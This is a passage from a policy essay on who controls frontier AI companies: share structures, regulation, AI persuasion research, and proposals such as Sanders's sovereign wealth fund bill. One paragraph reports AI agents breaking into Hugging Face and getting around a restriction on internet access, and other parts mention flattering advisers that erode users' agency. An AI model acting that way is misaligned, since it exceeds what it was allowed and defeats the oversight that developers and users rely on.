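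The share of rated conversations that were risky also grew between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether the models changed, the users changed, or different kinds of users left ratings. Companies could train assistants to avoid these patterns, but ordinary training may not be enough. Sharma and colleagues tested a system that scores answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and found that choosing the highest-scoring answers did not much change how often replies were disempowering.

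Most of these users had asked for guidance, but an AI system can also try to change people's minds on behalf of someone else. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with 19 professional canvassers from a British firm, who had typically each held about 10,000 such conversations. The canvassers shifted people's attitudes by 6.9 percentage points relative to a control group, and AI shifted them by 5.9 points more. The difference was larger for charitable giving, where the canvassers' effect was 6.6 points and AI's was between 16.6 and 26 points.

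The AI was especially good at explaining what a donation would achieve. A donor who learns what her ten pounds will buy may exercise better judgement than before, provided the information is true. The canvassers also had to persuade people by text, so they might do better on a doorstep, where they could use their voice and manner.

But a political party that relies on canvassers has to persuade them first. If they find the message repellent, they can stay at home, much as a soldier can refuse an order. A party that relies on AI needs only the money to run it and a company willing to supply it. *Polarization by Design* warned that AI makes persuasion cheaper, and AI now seems to make it more effective too. Pensioners' income depends on the vote, so this could matter more to them than flat wages.

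### From assistants to superintelligence

The studies of pay cover workers whom employers still need. A chatbot saves the Danish clerk some time, but she still has to decide what to ask it and check what it writes. If AI did her whole job, she would have no wage for her employer to raise. Two years of flat pay in Denmark are therefore weak evidence for or against Trammell and Patel's forecast for a fully automated economy. Two years is also a short time to judge by, since British workers waited much longer for their pay to catch up.

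The software company's experience with code review is probably a better guide, because it depended less on how capable the AI was. People reviewed a smaller share of the code because there was too much of it, and a superintelligent system would produce far more. The company also risked fairly little, since engineers can usually reverse a bad change to a program. A hospital or an army might insist on human approval for longer. But if each approver has a thousand decisions to check in a morning, they will approve most of them with very little scrutiny.

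A superintelligent adviser should make fewer factual mistakes than Claude did in 2025, so it might mislead people less often by accident. Flattery could be harder to remove, because users reward it. Even an adviser that was always right could reduce people's agency, and this would be difficult to detect. Sharma and colleagues recognise that someone has acted against his own values mainly when he says he regrets it. A man whose AI adviser ran his diary, diet and friendships well would have nothing to regret, so they might count him as at risk but would never count him as having lost anything.

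## Who controls the companies that build frontier AI

The company that trains an AI adviser can change its advice, raise its price or withdraw it. Companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day, also decide whether a business or an army may use those models. Often, the people with the right to make these decisions do not receive most of the profit.

### How a tenth of the shares can outvote the rest

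Suppose a company has 100 shares. Its founder owns 10, with ten votes each, and investors own the other 90, with one vote each. The founder has 100 of the 190 votes, or 53 per cent, so he wins every vote, but he receives only 10 per cent of any dividend. Such arrangements used to be unusual. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that 41 per cent of the companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10 per cent over the previous 45 years.

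The founder can still lose his majority by raising money. If the company sells another 20 one-vote shares, he has 100 of 210 votes, or 48 per cent, and the other shareholders can outvote him by all voting together. A founder who needs billions for data centres therefore has some reason to keep investors happy.

Investors could refuse to buy shares with so few votes, but these shares have performed well. In figures from 1980 onwards that Lichtenberg cites, newly listed technology companies with several classes of shares outperformed similar stocks by about 19 percentage points in the three years after listing, while those with a single class slightly underperformed. Founder control may not be the reason, since the founders of the most promising companies can demand the best terms. Either way, most investors seem content to receive income without control.

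### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise money. It capped investors' returns, and the cap for the first investors was 100 times their investment. The nonprofit would get anything above the cap.

OpenAI abolished its limit on investors' returns in October 2025, when it turned its for-profit arm into a more ordinary company. Maginative's *OpenAI Completes Restructuring* describes the result as nonprofit control with unlimited returns for investors. If an early investor whose returns had been capped at 1 billion dollars now holds a stake that grows to 3 billion, he keeps all of it. Under the old limit, the nonprofit would have received 2 billion.

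The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds shares instead. They were worth about 130 billion dollars at the time, according to *Built to benefit everyone* by Taylor (2025), who chairs OpenAI's board. They made up 26 per cent of the company. Employees, former employees and outside investors held 47 per cent, according to The American Bazaar, and Microsoft held the remaining 27 per cent. The Foundation will also get extra shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years, according to Neowin's *OpenAI cements new corporate structure for long-term AGI mission*.

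The OpenAI Foundation's 26 per cent stake in OpenAI has probably shrunk since. SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date* reports that OpenAI raised 122 billion dollars in March 2026 at a valuation of 852 billion, including the new money, so the new investors got about 14 per cent of the company. If the Foundation bought none of those shares and nothing else changed, its stake fell to about 22 per cent but rose in value to around 190 billion dollars.

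This dilution doesn't weaken the Foundation's control, because that control comes from special rights to appoint every director of the business, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, and not from how many shares the Foundation owns. The page lists eight people on the Foundation's board, including Sam Altman, the chief executive of the business, whom the board is supposed to supervise. Neither the public nor the company's investors elect the board's members.

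Microsoft also has a right, separate from any votes or dividends, to use OpenAI's technology until 2032, including any AGI that an independent panel verifies (Fortune, 2025). Even if the Foundation's directors wanted to keep such an AGI from being used commercially, they would already have promised Microsoft access to it.

### Anthropic's founders and trustees

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Investors valued the company at about $2 trillion when trading opened, including shares it had promised but not yet issued, according to Moran's *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (2026).

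Share buyers got very little control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single special share, called Class F, which has 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters and no right to any income. The seven co-founders hold it through their own company. They keep this majority however many new shares Anthropic issues, whereas a founder with ten votes a share could lose a majority through dilution.

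Anthropic's founders also own ordinary shares, about 240 million each. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists the holdings, which together make up roughly a tenth of the company. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 per cent of this equity. Together, they would then be entitled to about 2 per cent of Anthropic's profits but would still have most of the votes. Each remaining founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so four of them can decide. If most of them can't agree, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public's.

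These votes choose only three of the seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of up to five trustees with no financial stake in the company, chooses the other four. Its members include Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The trust can't dismiss Dario Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, but it can replace most of the directors with people willing to dismiss him.

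It is less clear whether the trust could win a serious fight with the founders. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if employees side with them. Employees have a special class of shares with votes on a few matters, mostly in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. Mowshowitz also thinks the trustees look better qualified to oversee a company than to judge the safety of AI.

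The founders' special share lapses 450 days after the number of founders still at Anthropic has stayed below three for 90 days, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The trust's share has no end date. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* adds that directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, which slows a hostile takeover.

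Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' profits against the interests of people the company materially affects and its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A household that lost both its jobs to Claude would surely count as materially affected, but it could not sue the directors for ignoring its interests. Delaware law lets only shareholders bring such a case, and in a listed company they must own at least 2 per cent of the shares or 2 million dollars' worth, whichever is less.

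### A dozen people

Elon Musk has firmer control of SpaceX, which absorbed his AI company, xAI, in 2026 and went public in June. SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes shares that carry ten votes each and let their holders elect most of the board. Semafor's *SpaceX IPO filing lays out Musk’s interplanetary manifesto* puts Musk's share of the votes at 85 per cent. The company can also force some shareholder disputes into private arbitration instead of open court, according to Reuters' *Musk and insiders to retain voting control of SpaceX after IPO*.

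Mark Zuckerberg has most of the shareholder votes at Meta, although he owns well under a fifth of the company. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have slightly more than half the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent company, through shares with ten votes each. Neither runs Alphabet day to day, but together they can remove the chief executive who does.

| Company | Who can choose most of the directors | On the stock market |
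|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The eight directors of its Foundation | No |
| Anthropic | Up to five trustees | Since November 2026 |
| SpaceX (including xAI) | Elon Musk | Since June 2026 |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Since 2012 |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, if they agree | Since 2004 |

OpenAI applied confidentially for a stock market listing in June, but Altman said in September that the company would not list in 2026 because of concerns about AI safety. *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* (2026) reports that people expect the listing by early 2027.

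If the trust and the Foundation decide by simple majority, three trustees could choose most of the board at one of those two companies, and five Foundation directors could do so at the other. With Musk, Zuckerberg, Page and Brin, that makes twelve people who could choose who runs five of the leading AI companies. Those at different companies would not have to coordinate, and several of the twelve are bitter rivals.

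Giving ordinary shareholders more votes might not make the rest of us better off. Most of them want a higher share price, and they might replace a chief executive who held back a profitable model because it was dangerous. Anthropic warns investors that it may give up such opportunities, and its founders can do so without worrying about a shareholder revolt. This is the same argument as the one for a well-meaning ruler, and it has the same weakness, because the voting structure would also protect the founders if they ignored safety.

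### Who owns the computers

A company can have complete control over its own board and still depend on another company's computers. Google probably owns more AI computing power than any other company, since it designs its own chips and buys Nvidia's. Amazon, Microsoft and Meta also own a great deal. According to Reuters, SpaceX's capital spending on AI was $12.7 billion in 2025, compared with total capital spending of $72 billion at Meta.

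Anthropic rents most of its computing power. By November 2026 it had committed about 895 billion dollars to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). About 70 billion of this falls due within a year. The contracts include 111 billion dollars for Google, 110 billion for Amazon and 31 billion for Microsoft, which Anthropic must pay whether or not it uses the computers. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) also lists smaller suppliers, such as Nscale and Lambda.

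Google owns more than 100 billion dollars' worth of Anthropic, almost certainly without voting rights, and competes with it through its Gemini models. It also rents computers to Anthropic and sells Claude to its own cloud customers. Google, Amazon and other cloud partners bring in about 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue. A supplier in this position could do Anthropic a lot of harm by refusing to renew a contract, whatever its rights as a shareholder. But Google would also lose a huge customer and damage its own investment.

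Even Musk rents computers to a competitor. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for three years, or $45 billion in total, to use a data centre in Tennessee. This is some evidence against the idea that whoever owns the computers will keep everyone else out. Anthropic got to the front of the industry in five years without owning many data centres, because the companies that owned computers preferred to rent them out. They might stop if they could earn more by running their own models on the same machines.

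### Control in use

In August 2026 OpenAI gave notice that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models in November. SpaceX, one of OpenAI's main rivals, had just bought Cursor, which makes a popular tool for programmers. Cursor had built part of its business on OpenAI's models, but its access always depended on a contract that OpenAI could end.

Cursor could switch to other companies' models, or to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run but which tend to lag behind the best. Its programmers were probably more inconvenienced than harmed. The household would be worse off if the company that pays its dividend also supplied its AI doctor and lawyer, because it couldn't easily replace all three at once. The household would then have good reason to avoid offending the company, even before anyone mentioned ending its access.

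The companies have also used their control to stop their own work. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. In September, after another agent got around a restriction on its internet access, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Anthropic also suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. The companies deserve credit for these pauses, which cost them money. But the same people decided when to stop, what counted as safe enough and when to start again.

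On the day Anthropic listed, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe and under human control. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he wrote, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Mowshowitz, however, interprets the company's prospectus to mean that it will let outside evaluators in but will not slow down much unless the rest of the industry does too. He also says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it does not use AI to build better AI. Amodei's promise and the prospectus could both be sincere, but a promise to pause is hard to rely on if the company expects to fall behind by keeping it.

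Anthropic's clash with the US defence department is the clearest case of an AI company refusing a government. According to NPR's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026), Anthropic would not allow the military to use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, while the department wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. The department then labelled Anthropic a risk to its supply chain, Anthropic sued, and the first court rulings were mixed. Anthropic still raised 81 billion dollars later in the year.

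This can be seen as a private company overruling an elected government without being asked to. It also resembles a soldier refusing an order. If AI replaces soldiers, the companies that supply it may be among the few left who can refuse, and one company's refusal could apply to a million machines at once. But that refusal achieves little if the government can buy a similar model from a competitor.

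### Who can overrule the companies

In September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed an accord at the White House promising better internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so compliance depends on the companies' fear of embarrassment or of displeasing the president.

The European Union has more formal power. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce its rules for general-purpose AI models. It can demand information, fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue, and restrict a model or order it off the European market. Anthropic's revenue was about 35 billion dollars in the year to September, so the largest fine would be around a billion, which the company could easily pay from its over 130 billion in cash and short-term investments. Losing the European market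 would hurt Anthropic much more, but it would also hurt European businesses that depended on the model, which would make the Commission hesitate.

American states have started to pass laws of their own. California requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and protects employees who raise concerns. The maximum fine is 1 million dollars per violation, which Anthropic took in about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A similar New York law takes effect in January 2027. These laws can make facts public, which helps voters and journalists, but the fines alone won't change what a company of this size does.

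State officials may have had more influence over OpenAI's restructuring, which the company completed only after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Both can sue to protect a charity's purposes, and they had this power over OpenAI because it had started as a nonprofit. They would have much less say over how Meta or SpaceX distributed votes among shareholders.

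Courts also hear claims from people who say the companies have harmed or endangered them. Moran reports that a coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of causing catastrophic harm. A successful claim could force a company to change its conduct, but the threat of damages is a weak deterrent against the worst outcomes because a company can't pay more than it has. Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic incident could cost more than it could insure against.

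Local opposition may be a more effective check than it looks. Anthropic lists resistance to new data centres among its business risks and says this resistance has become better organised. A town can refuse permission for a data centre without understanding AI or winning a national election. But the builder can then go elsewhere, and the town loses the tax revenue.

Staff have come closer than anyone else to overruling the owners. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman, as it was entitled to do. Nearly all the employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and within five days he was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. The staff had more bargaining power than the board because OpenAI was worth little without them.

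The episode shows that formal control can fail, but not that staff will use their power for the public's benefit. OpenAI's employees had a financial interest as shareholders, and they restored the chief executive rather than restraining him. Their power may also be temporary. Anthropic had only about 5,300 employees in September 2026, and Mowshowitz describes its core plan as getting AI to improve AI. If that succeeds, researchers will no longer be able to halt a company by resigning, just as the company becomes more powerful.

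### Paying for friendlier laws

The owners can also spend money to change the rules. Leading the Future, a political fund opposed to strict state regulation, started in August 2025 with over $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Meta set up its own funds. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards, so some of the industry's political spending opposes the rest.

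It is hard to tell how much the industry's lobbying has achieved. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposal that would have stopped states from regulating AI for years, which much of the industry had supported. New York passed its law despite heavy lobbying, though the governor insisted on weakening it first. That December, President Trump ordered federal officials to challenge state AI laws in court. This was much closer to what the industry wanted, but his administration also had its own reasons for opposing regulation. So far the companies seem to have been better at weakening laws than at preventing them.

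That could change as the companies get richer. One per cent of Anthropic's revenue over the year to September 2026 is about 350 million dollars, more than three times what Leading the Future started with. In a fully automated economy, politicians could worry more about losing the companies' taxes than their donations.

### How secure the owners are

Today's owners may not stay in charge permanently, because their companies' positions are still insecure enough that they have to worry about the next model. People who disagreed with OpenAI's leaders founded Anthropic less than six years ago. Its revenue rose from $2.5 billion in the first nine months of 2025 to $33.2 billion in the same period of 2026. Growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, which Mowshowitz attributes partly to customers finding its models less impressive than OpenAI's. Musk could not keep xAI going as a separate company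 and folded it into SpaceX, whose satellite business helps cover its losses.

Competition mainly decides which owner is ahead. When a customer switches from OpenAI to Anthropic, control over the AI they use passes from eight directors to some trustees and founders, and the customer gains no vote. The freedom to leave still has some value, since a company that treats its users badly can lose them within months. A household that receives a dividend has less of this freedom, because people can choose where to buy AI more easily than they can choose who pays them a dividend.

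Competition also makes the owners less free than their formal control suggests. If Anthropic's founders can't slow down without losing to a rival, their 50.1 per cent gives them control over the company but not over the pace of AI development. Kulveit and colleagues predicted roughly this pressure, with firms handing more decisions to AI because their competitors do. A company well ahead of the others could be more careful, but it would also have fewer rivals to constrain it.

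The main reason to worry about entrenchment is how long these arrangements last. An unpopular prime minister has to face an election within a few years, but Musk can lose control of SpaceX only by giving up shares, and the special share at Anthropic lasts until most of its founders have gone. If superintelligence arrives in the next decade, the people who control these companies now, or their chosen successors, will probably control them then.

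### Whether a state would share control more widely

Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026) reports that when OpenAI applied for its listing, Altman argued that AI should be broadly distributed rather than controlled by a handful of companies or governments. The easiest alternative to a handful of companies, though, is a government. State control would be far wider by the standard of who gets a vote, since every adult in a democracy can vote on who governs, while nobody outside the trust can vote on who joins it.

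State ownership might not spread control more widely in practice. If the United States took over the leading AI companies, the president and a few officials would probably run them, with much of the work kept secret for military reasons. Voters could remove the president after up to four years, but they could judge only by what they were allowed to know. Norway's parliament has managed the country's oil money in public for decades, but a state can also be run by an emir and his ministers, as in Kuwait, who share control no more widely than Musk does.

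A government takeover would also remove an existing check. The defence department and Anthropic could fight in court because they were separate, and each needed something from the other. SpaceX gets about a fifth of its revenue from the US government, which gives officials some influence over Musk. He also has some influence over them, and SpaceX has warned investors that it may put its planned data centres in space ahead of new government work. If the government owned the companies, an official who wanted to use AI against his opponents would have one fewer group to persuade.

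Keeping companies and governments separate therefore seems safer than giving either one everything, at least while governments still depend on their voters. But the two could still make deals with each other at the public's expense, and government ownership of shares wouldn't by itself prevent that. If the US government had spent $81 billion to buy every share Anthropic sold in November, it still couldn't have elected a director against the founders' wishes.

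## Proposals to give the public a share of AI

Two American proposals from 2026 would give the public shares in AI companies without the government buying them. OpenAI has suggested a fund that would pay citizens returns from AI, and has discussed donating some of its stock. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to take half of every large AI company, including half the votes.

### OpenAI's fund

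OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposes a fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, including people who own no investments. The fund is one of 20 ideas in the paper, which OpenAI calls "early and exploratory". Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* quotes the main passage on the fund. It could hold long-term investments in AI companies and other companies that use AI, and pay the returns directly to citizens. OpenAI leaves policymakers and AI companies to work out where the first assets would come from, and does not say who would vote the fund's shares.

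OpenAI has since proposed donating between 1 and 5 per cent of its equity to the US government, according to a Financial Times report cited in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*. In July, Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Floats Giving 5% Stake To Government* added that OpenAI wanted the other major American AI companies to set aside 5 per cent too, for a fund like Alaska's. It was unclear whether those companies would agree.

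President Trump has spoken favourably but vaguely about the idea. In June he told reporters that "pieces could be given to the American public", which would become a partner in the companies, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Administration Reportedly In Talks For U.S. Government Stake In OpenAI*. His administration's earlier deal with the chipmaker Intel may indicate what he would accept. The government took nearly 10 per cent of Intel in 2025 but no seats on its board (Thubron, 2026, *US government could take a stake in OpenAI*).

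Anthropic was reportedly not part of the talks. But it has proposed national wealth funds with stakes in AI, according to a summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* from Sanders's office. The bill itself quotes Anthropic as wanting such a fund to "shape the sector's behavior" as well as spread the wealth. That goes further than OpenAI's description, since a fund could hardly do that without votes or some other power over the companies.

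### Half of every class of share

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the US Senate on 18 June. It would cover any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from large AI models, AI data centres, the chips and computers inside them, or advanced robots. Each company would pay a one-time tax in new shares. A company with 100 shares would have to issue another 100 to the Treasury, halving every existing owner's stake. The OpenAI Foundation's stake, for example, would fall from about 22 per cent to 11.

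The government would get half of every class of share, so founders with extra votes would lose much of their advantage. If SpaceX's AI business kept SpaceX's present voting rules, Elon Musk's share of the votes would fall from 85 per cent to 42.5, while the government would have 50 per cent and everyone else 7.5. Musk could no longer decide a shareholder vote alone. The government could block any proposal, but would need support from a few other shareholders to pass one.

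In an op-ed, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders promises the public "equal representation" on each company's board. The bill is weaker, because it gives the government only as many directors as its shares entitle it to elect. The Foundation has a special right to appoint every OpenAI director, so the government might own half the company and choose none of them, unless a court decided that this right belonged to a class of stock. At Anthropic, the government would presumably get a copy of the special share that lets the trustees choose most of the directors, but the bill leaves unclear which of the two shares would carry that power.

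Raising money would also cost existing owners more. Whenever a company issued shares later, including to its staff, it would have to give the government the same number. Suppose a company worth $200 billion, half of it public, sells new shares for $20 billion. It is now worth $220 billion and the government still owns half, so the public stake has grown by $10 billion at the expense of the earlier private owners. This lends some support to the concern of the American Action Forum, a think tank, that the bill would slow innovation. People who think AI is moving too fast may see that as a point in the bill's favour.

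Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to split off their AI operations, which is very little time to divide a company like Google. Reason (2026), a libertarian magazine, objects that the bill seizes property and adds a new system of regulation. The LPE Project, a group of legal scholars on the left, replies in effect that the public has already contributed, because the models would be worthless without its data. This is a better argument for paying the public something than for any particular percentage.

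| | OpenAI's fund | Sanders's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the assets | Undecided, perhaps donations of up to 5% of each company | New shares equal to half of each large AI company |
| Who would vote the shares | Not specified | Seven commissioners, whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms |
| What citizens could enforce | Nothing so far | No right to a payment, or to challenge how the commissioners vote |
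| Status | Reported talks, with no final terms | In committee, and due to lapse in January 2027 |

wtfvote.us' *A bill to amend the Internal Revenue Code of 1986* (2026) lists no action on the bill after its referral to the Senate Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it. Roll Call (2026) called it unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January, though Sanders could reintroduce it.

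### From 824 dollars to a wage

In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Sanders's office estimates that paying out 5 per cent of the fund each year would give everyone in America more than $1,000. A more cautious payout of 4 per cent would be $280 billion a year, or about $824 for each of 340 million people.

OpenAI's version would pay far less. If $7 trillion is half of what the companies are worth, a 5 per cent stake in them would be worth $700 billion and pay each person $82 a year. A 5 per cent stake in OpenAI alone, at its March valuation of $852 billion, would pay each person $5 a year.

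The household in the first example earned $60,000 from two jobs, or $30,000 for each adult. Paying $30,000 to every person in the country would take a fund of $255 trillion, about 36 times as large as Sanders's. The companies would have to be worth $510 trillion. All the world's listed shares are worth at most about $157 trillion today, judging by the value of Norway's 1.5 per cent.

| Growth of the fund each year, after inflation and payments | Years until it pays $30,000 per person |
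|---|---|
| 5% | 74 |
| 10% | 38 |
| 20% | 20 |
| 50% | 9 |

Two parents with two children would receive four payments, so for them the fund would need to grow only 18-fold. Cheap AI-made goods would also let each dollar buy more. Growth on this scale is conceivable under full automation, since output rose 97-fold or more in several rows of the earlier table. But if people lost their jobs long before the companies grew that much, $824 a year would not cover their rent.

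The first payments might be smaller than that. Under the bill, the payments must not require the fund to sell shares, so the cash would have to come mainly from dividends. The companies would have to pay $560 billion a year in dividends for the government's half to reach $280 billion. OpenAI spent $2.22 for every dollar it earned in the first quarter of 2026, according to Asianet Newsable, and cannot afford to pay a dividend. The commissioners could still choose to sell shares, but the fund would lose votes with each sale.

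### Who controls the capital

Trammell and Ho sort redistribution schemes by how much control over capital they give people, from least to most.

| Scheme | What people would have |
|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Whatever the owners choose to give them |
| Universal basic income | Cash, and a vote for the politicians who tax and regulate the companies |
| Public wealth fund | A vote for politicians who also control shares in the companies |
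| Universal basic capital | Shares of their own, with dividends and possibly votes |
| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Machines that they can also physically direct, stop or destroy |

The household's discretionary dividend belongs in the first row. Both 2026 proposals are wealth funds, but OpenAI's would give people little more control than a basic income if nobody voted its shares. Trammell and Ho warn that control isn't really a single quantity. A democratic fund that used its votes aggressively might give people more influence than they would have as millions of uncoordinated shareholders.

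Trammell and Ho see some reasons not to rely on government cash payments, which people could use to buy shares if control over capital is worth having. People who are used to living on wages may save too little or invest badly. Widely spread ownership may also protect everyone, including those who wouldn't have bought shares, by making it harder for a few owners to dominate. And a large fund can invest in private companies that small savers can't.

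They include the kill switches mainly to take the idea to its limit, and say that doing this wrong would be immensely risky. Turning off machines would work like a strike, with capital withdrawn instead of labour, but it might put little pressure on the other owners. If citizens owned a fifth of the machines in the earlier example, with an elasticity of 3 and 1,000 times the original capital, and shut them all down, output would fall by about 20 per cent, but the citizens would bear nearly all of the loss. The other owners' income would rise very slightly, because their machines would still be running and would be a little scarcer. The switches would give people real leverage only if they controlled machines that others couldn't do without, such as parts of the power grid, and a blackmailer would most like to control those same machines.

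### The same income from a tax

A tax can give people the same income as a public shareholding. Suppose one person's machines earn $190 a year and another's earn $10. If the government takes half of each person's machines and divides the $100 they earn equally, the first person has 95 + 50 = $145 and the second has 5 + 50 = $55. If it instead taxes the income from the machines at 50 per cent and divides the revenue equally, the two people also end up with $145 and $55.

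*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) uses a more general model to compare such policies as automation advances. Output in the model requires both physical capital, which includes chips and robots, and thinking, by people or AI software. As long as some essential tasks require a person, human work stays scarce and keeps a substantial share of income. Once AI can do every essential task, thinking is no longer scarce, because software can spread to whatever machines exist. Physical capital then becomes the bottleneck, and its share of income rises towards 100 per cent. The shares of human work and AI software both fall towards zero, although software's share may rise sharply first.

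If this is right, governments should be careful about relying on token taxes, which charge for the small units of text that AI models process. Such a tax could reduce inequality a lot at first, since so few people own the leading models, but software's share of income would eventually be too small for the tax to matter. Osmonbekov (2026) describes Representative Greg Casar's House bill to tax major AI companies on their tokens or revenue. The rate would rise automatically with unemployment, and the money would create jobs in areas such as housing construction. Linking the rate to unemployment is sensible, but in this model a tax on tokens would be weakest when machines could do all the work.

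The model also gives Sanders a reason to include chips, data centres and robots. A fund that held shares only in developers of AI models could end up with the wrong assets. However, Growiec and colleagues deliberately leave out how markets work and assume that each input earns roughly what it contributes. A company with the only superintelligent model might be able to charge a lot for it even if machines were plentiful.

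Some critics think a fund is unnecessary. Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, sees no need to "reinvent the wheel" and argues that AI companies differ greatly from the industries that usually pay for such funds. The United States already taxes corporate profits at 21 per cent, so the government resembles a shareholder without votes. It could raise that rate without splitting up Google, valuing private companies or putting officials on boards, and the tax would automatically cover future companies. OpenAI's own list includes shifting taxes towards capital, and Korinek and Lockwood's work on taxing consumption and monopoly profits gives governments other ways to replace lost revenue from wage taxes.

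Growiec and colleagues nevertheless think that shares could have an advantage, because a tax leaves the capital with owners who have an incentive to hide it, move it abroad or lobby against the payments. Suppose the machines' income grows tenfold, to $2,000, but the owners persuade the government to raise the payment only from $50 to $100. A 10 per cent tax now covers the payments, leaving the first person with $1,810 and the second with $190. If the public had owned half of the machines and the income from that half had still been divided equally, the two would have had $1,450 and $550 without anyone needing to vote for an increase.

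Public shares also keep earning if a company moves abroad, as Trammell and Ho point out. As sources of income alone, taxation and public shares are fairly close, and a country with honest tax collectors and politically powerful voters could do well with either. Taxation has the better case when the main danger is government control of AI, but shares do when it is the owners' influence over the tax code.

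### Taking the payment back

Congress could repeal a fund as easily as a tax. Under Sanders's bill, it could stop the payments without repealing the fund, because the bill only authorises Congress to spend 5 per cent of the fund's value each year. Congress would have to vote for the money every time, and could vote for none. It would also decide how much went to cash payments and how much to things like health care and housing. Alaska's politicians use the same power to shrink the state's dividend.

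Shares that people owned individually would have more legal protection. In 1960 the US Supreme Court decided that workers have no property right in their future Social Security benefits, so Congress can reduce them. But the Constitution requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property. (The AI companies would surely try to use the same rule against Sanders, and judges would have to decide whether a tax in stock amounts to taking property.)

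Individuals can also lose their shares by selling them. After Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in 1992, many sold them cheaply, and a small number of buyers ended up controlling much of the country's industry. Growiec and colleagues therefore say that nobody should be able to transfer their universal basic capital or accumulate other people's. This would keep ownership equal, but a shareholder who disliked how a company treated her could not leave by selling her shares, just as the household can't sell its claim to the dividend.

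### A government with half the votes

The commissioners in Sanders's bill would have a lot of power, so it matters who would choose them. The president would pick four from lists written by the Senate majority leader and three from lists written by the Speaker of the House. If one party held the presidency and both chambers of Congress, its leaders would write every list. No more than four commissioners could belong to the same party, but the other three could be independents or members of the opposition who tend to side with the party in power.

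The commissioners would serve for five years, and the president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. This might not protect them much, because the Supreme Court has since 2020 narrowed Congress's power to shield officials from dismissal by the president. The bill has some sensible precautions against private influence. Commissioners could not own shares in AI companies or work for one for five years after leaving office, and they would have to publish their votes every quarter.

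The directors they chose could put worker welfare, public safety and several other goals ahead of profit, and nobody could sue them for it, so they could oppose releasing a dangerous model even if it would make billions. But officials who wanted to use AI against their opponents could also claim to be protecting public safety. Anthropic would have found it harder to refuse the military if the government had held half its votes.

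Sanders's bill forbids the commissioners to vote in a way that coordinates the competitive conduct of companies in the same market, which could frustrate his own purpose. He says the American people must be able to slow AI down. The companies say they can't slow down alone because they would lose to their rivals, so the obvious answer is for the government to use its votes to slow all of them at once. A company that wanted to keep going could argue that the bill forbids votes for a joint slowdown.

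A small stake without votes would give the government less direct control, but it could still affect how the government behaves. Thubron reports that critics worry officials would be both shareholders in the companies and their regulators. If the government held 5 per cent of OpenAI, a rule that cut the company's value by $100 billion would cost the public fund $5 billion. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may be looking for insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. Donating a 5 per cent stake could be a fairly cheap way to get it.

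### When voters live on AI profits

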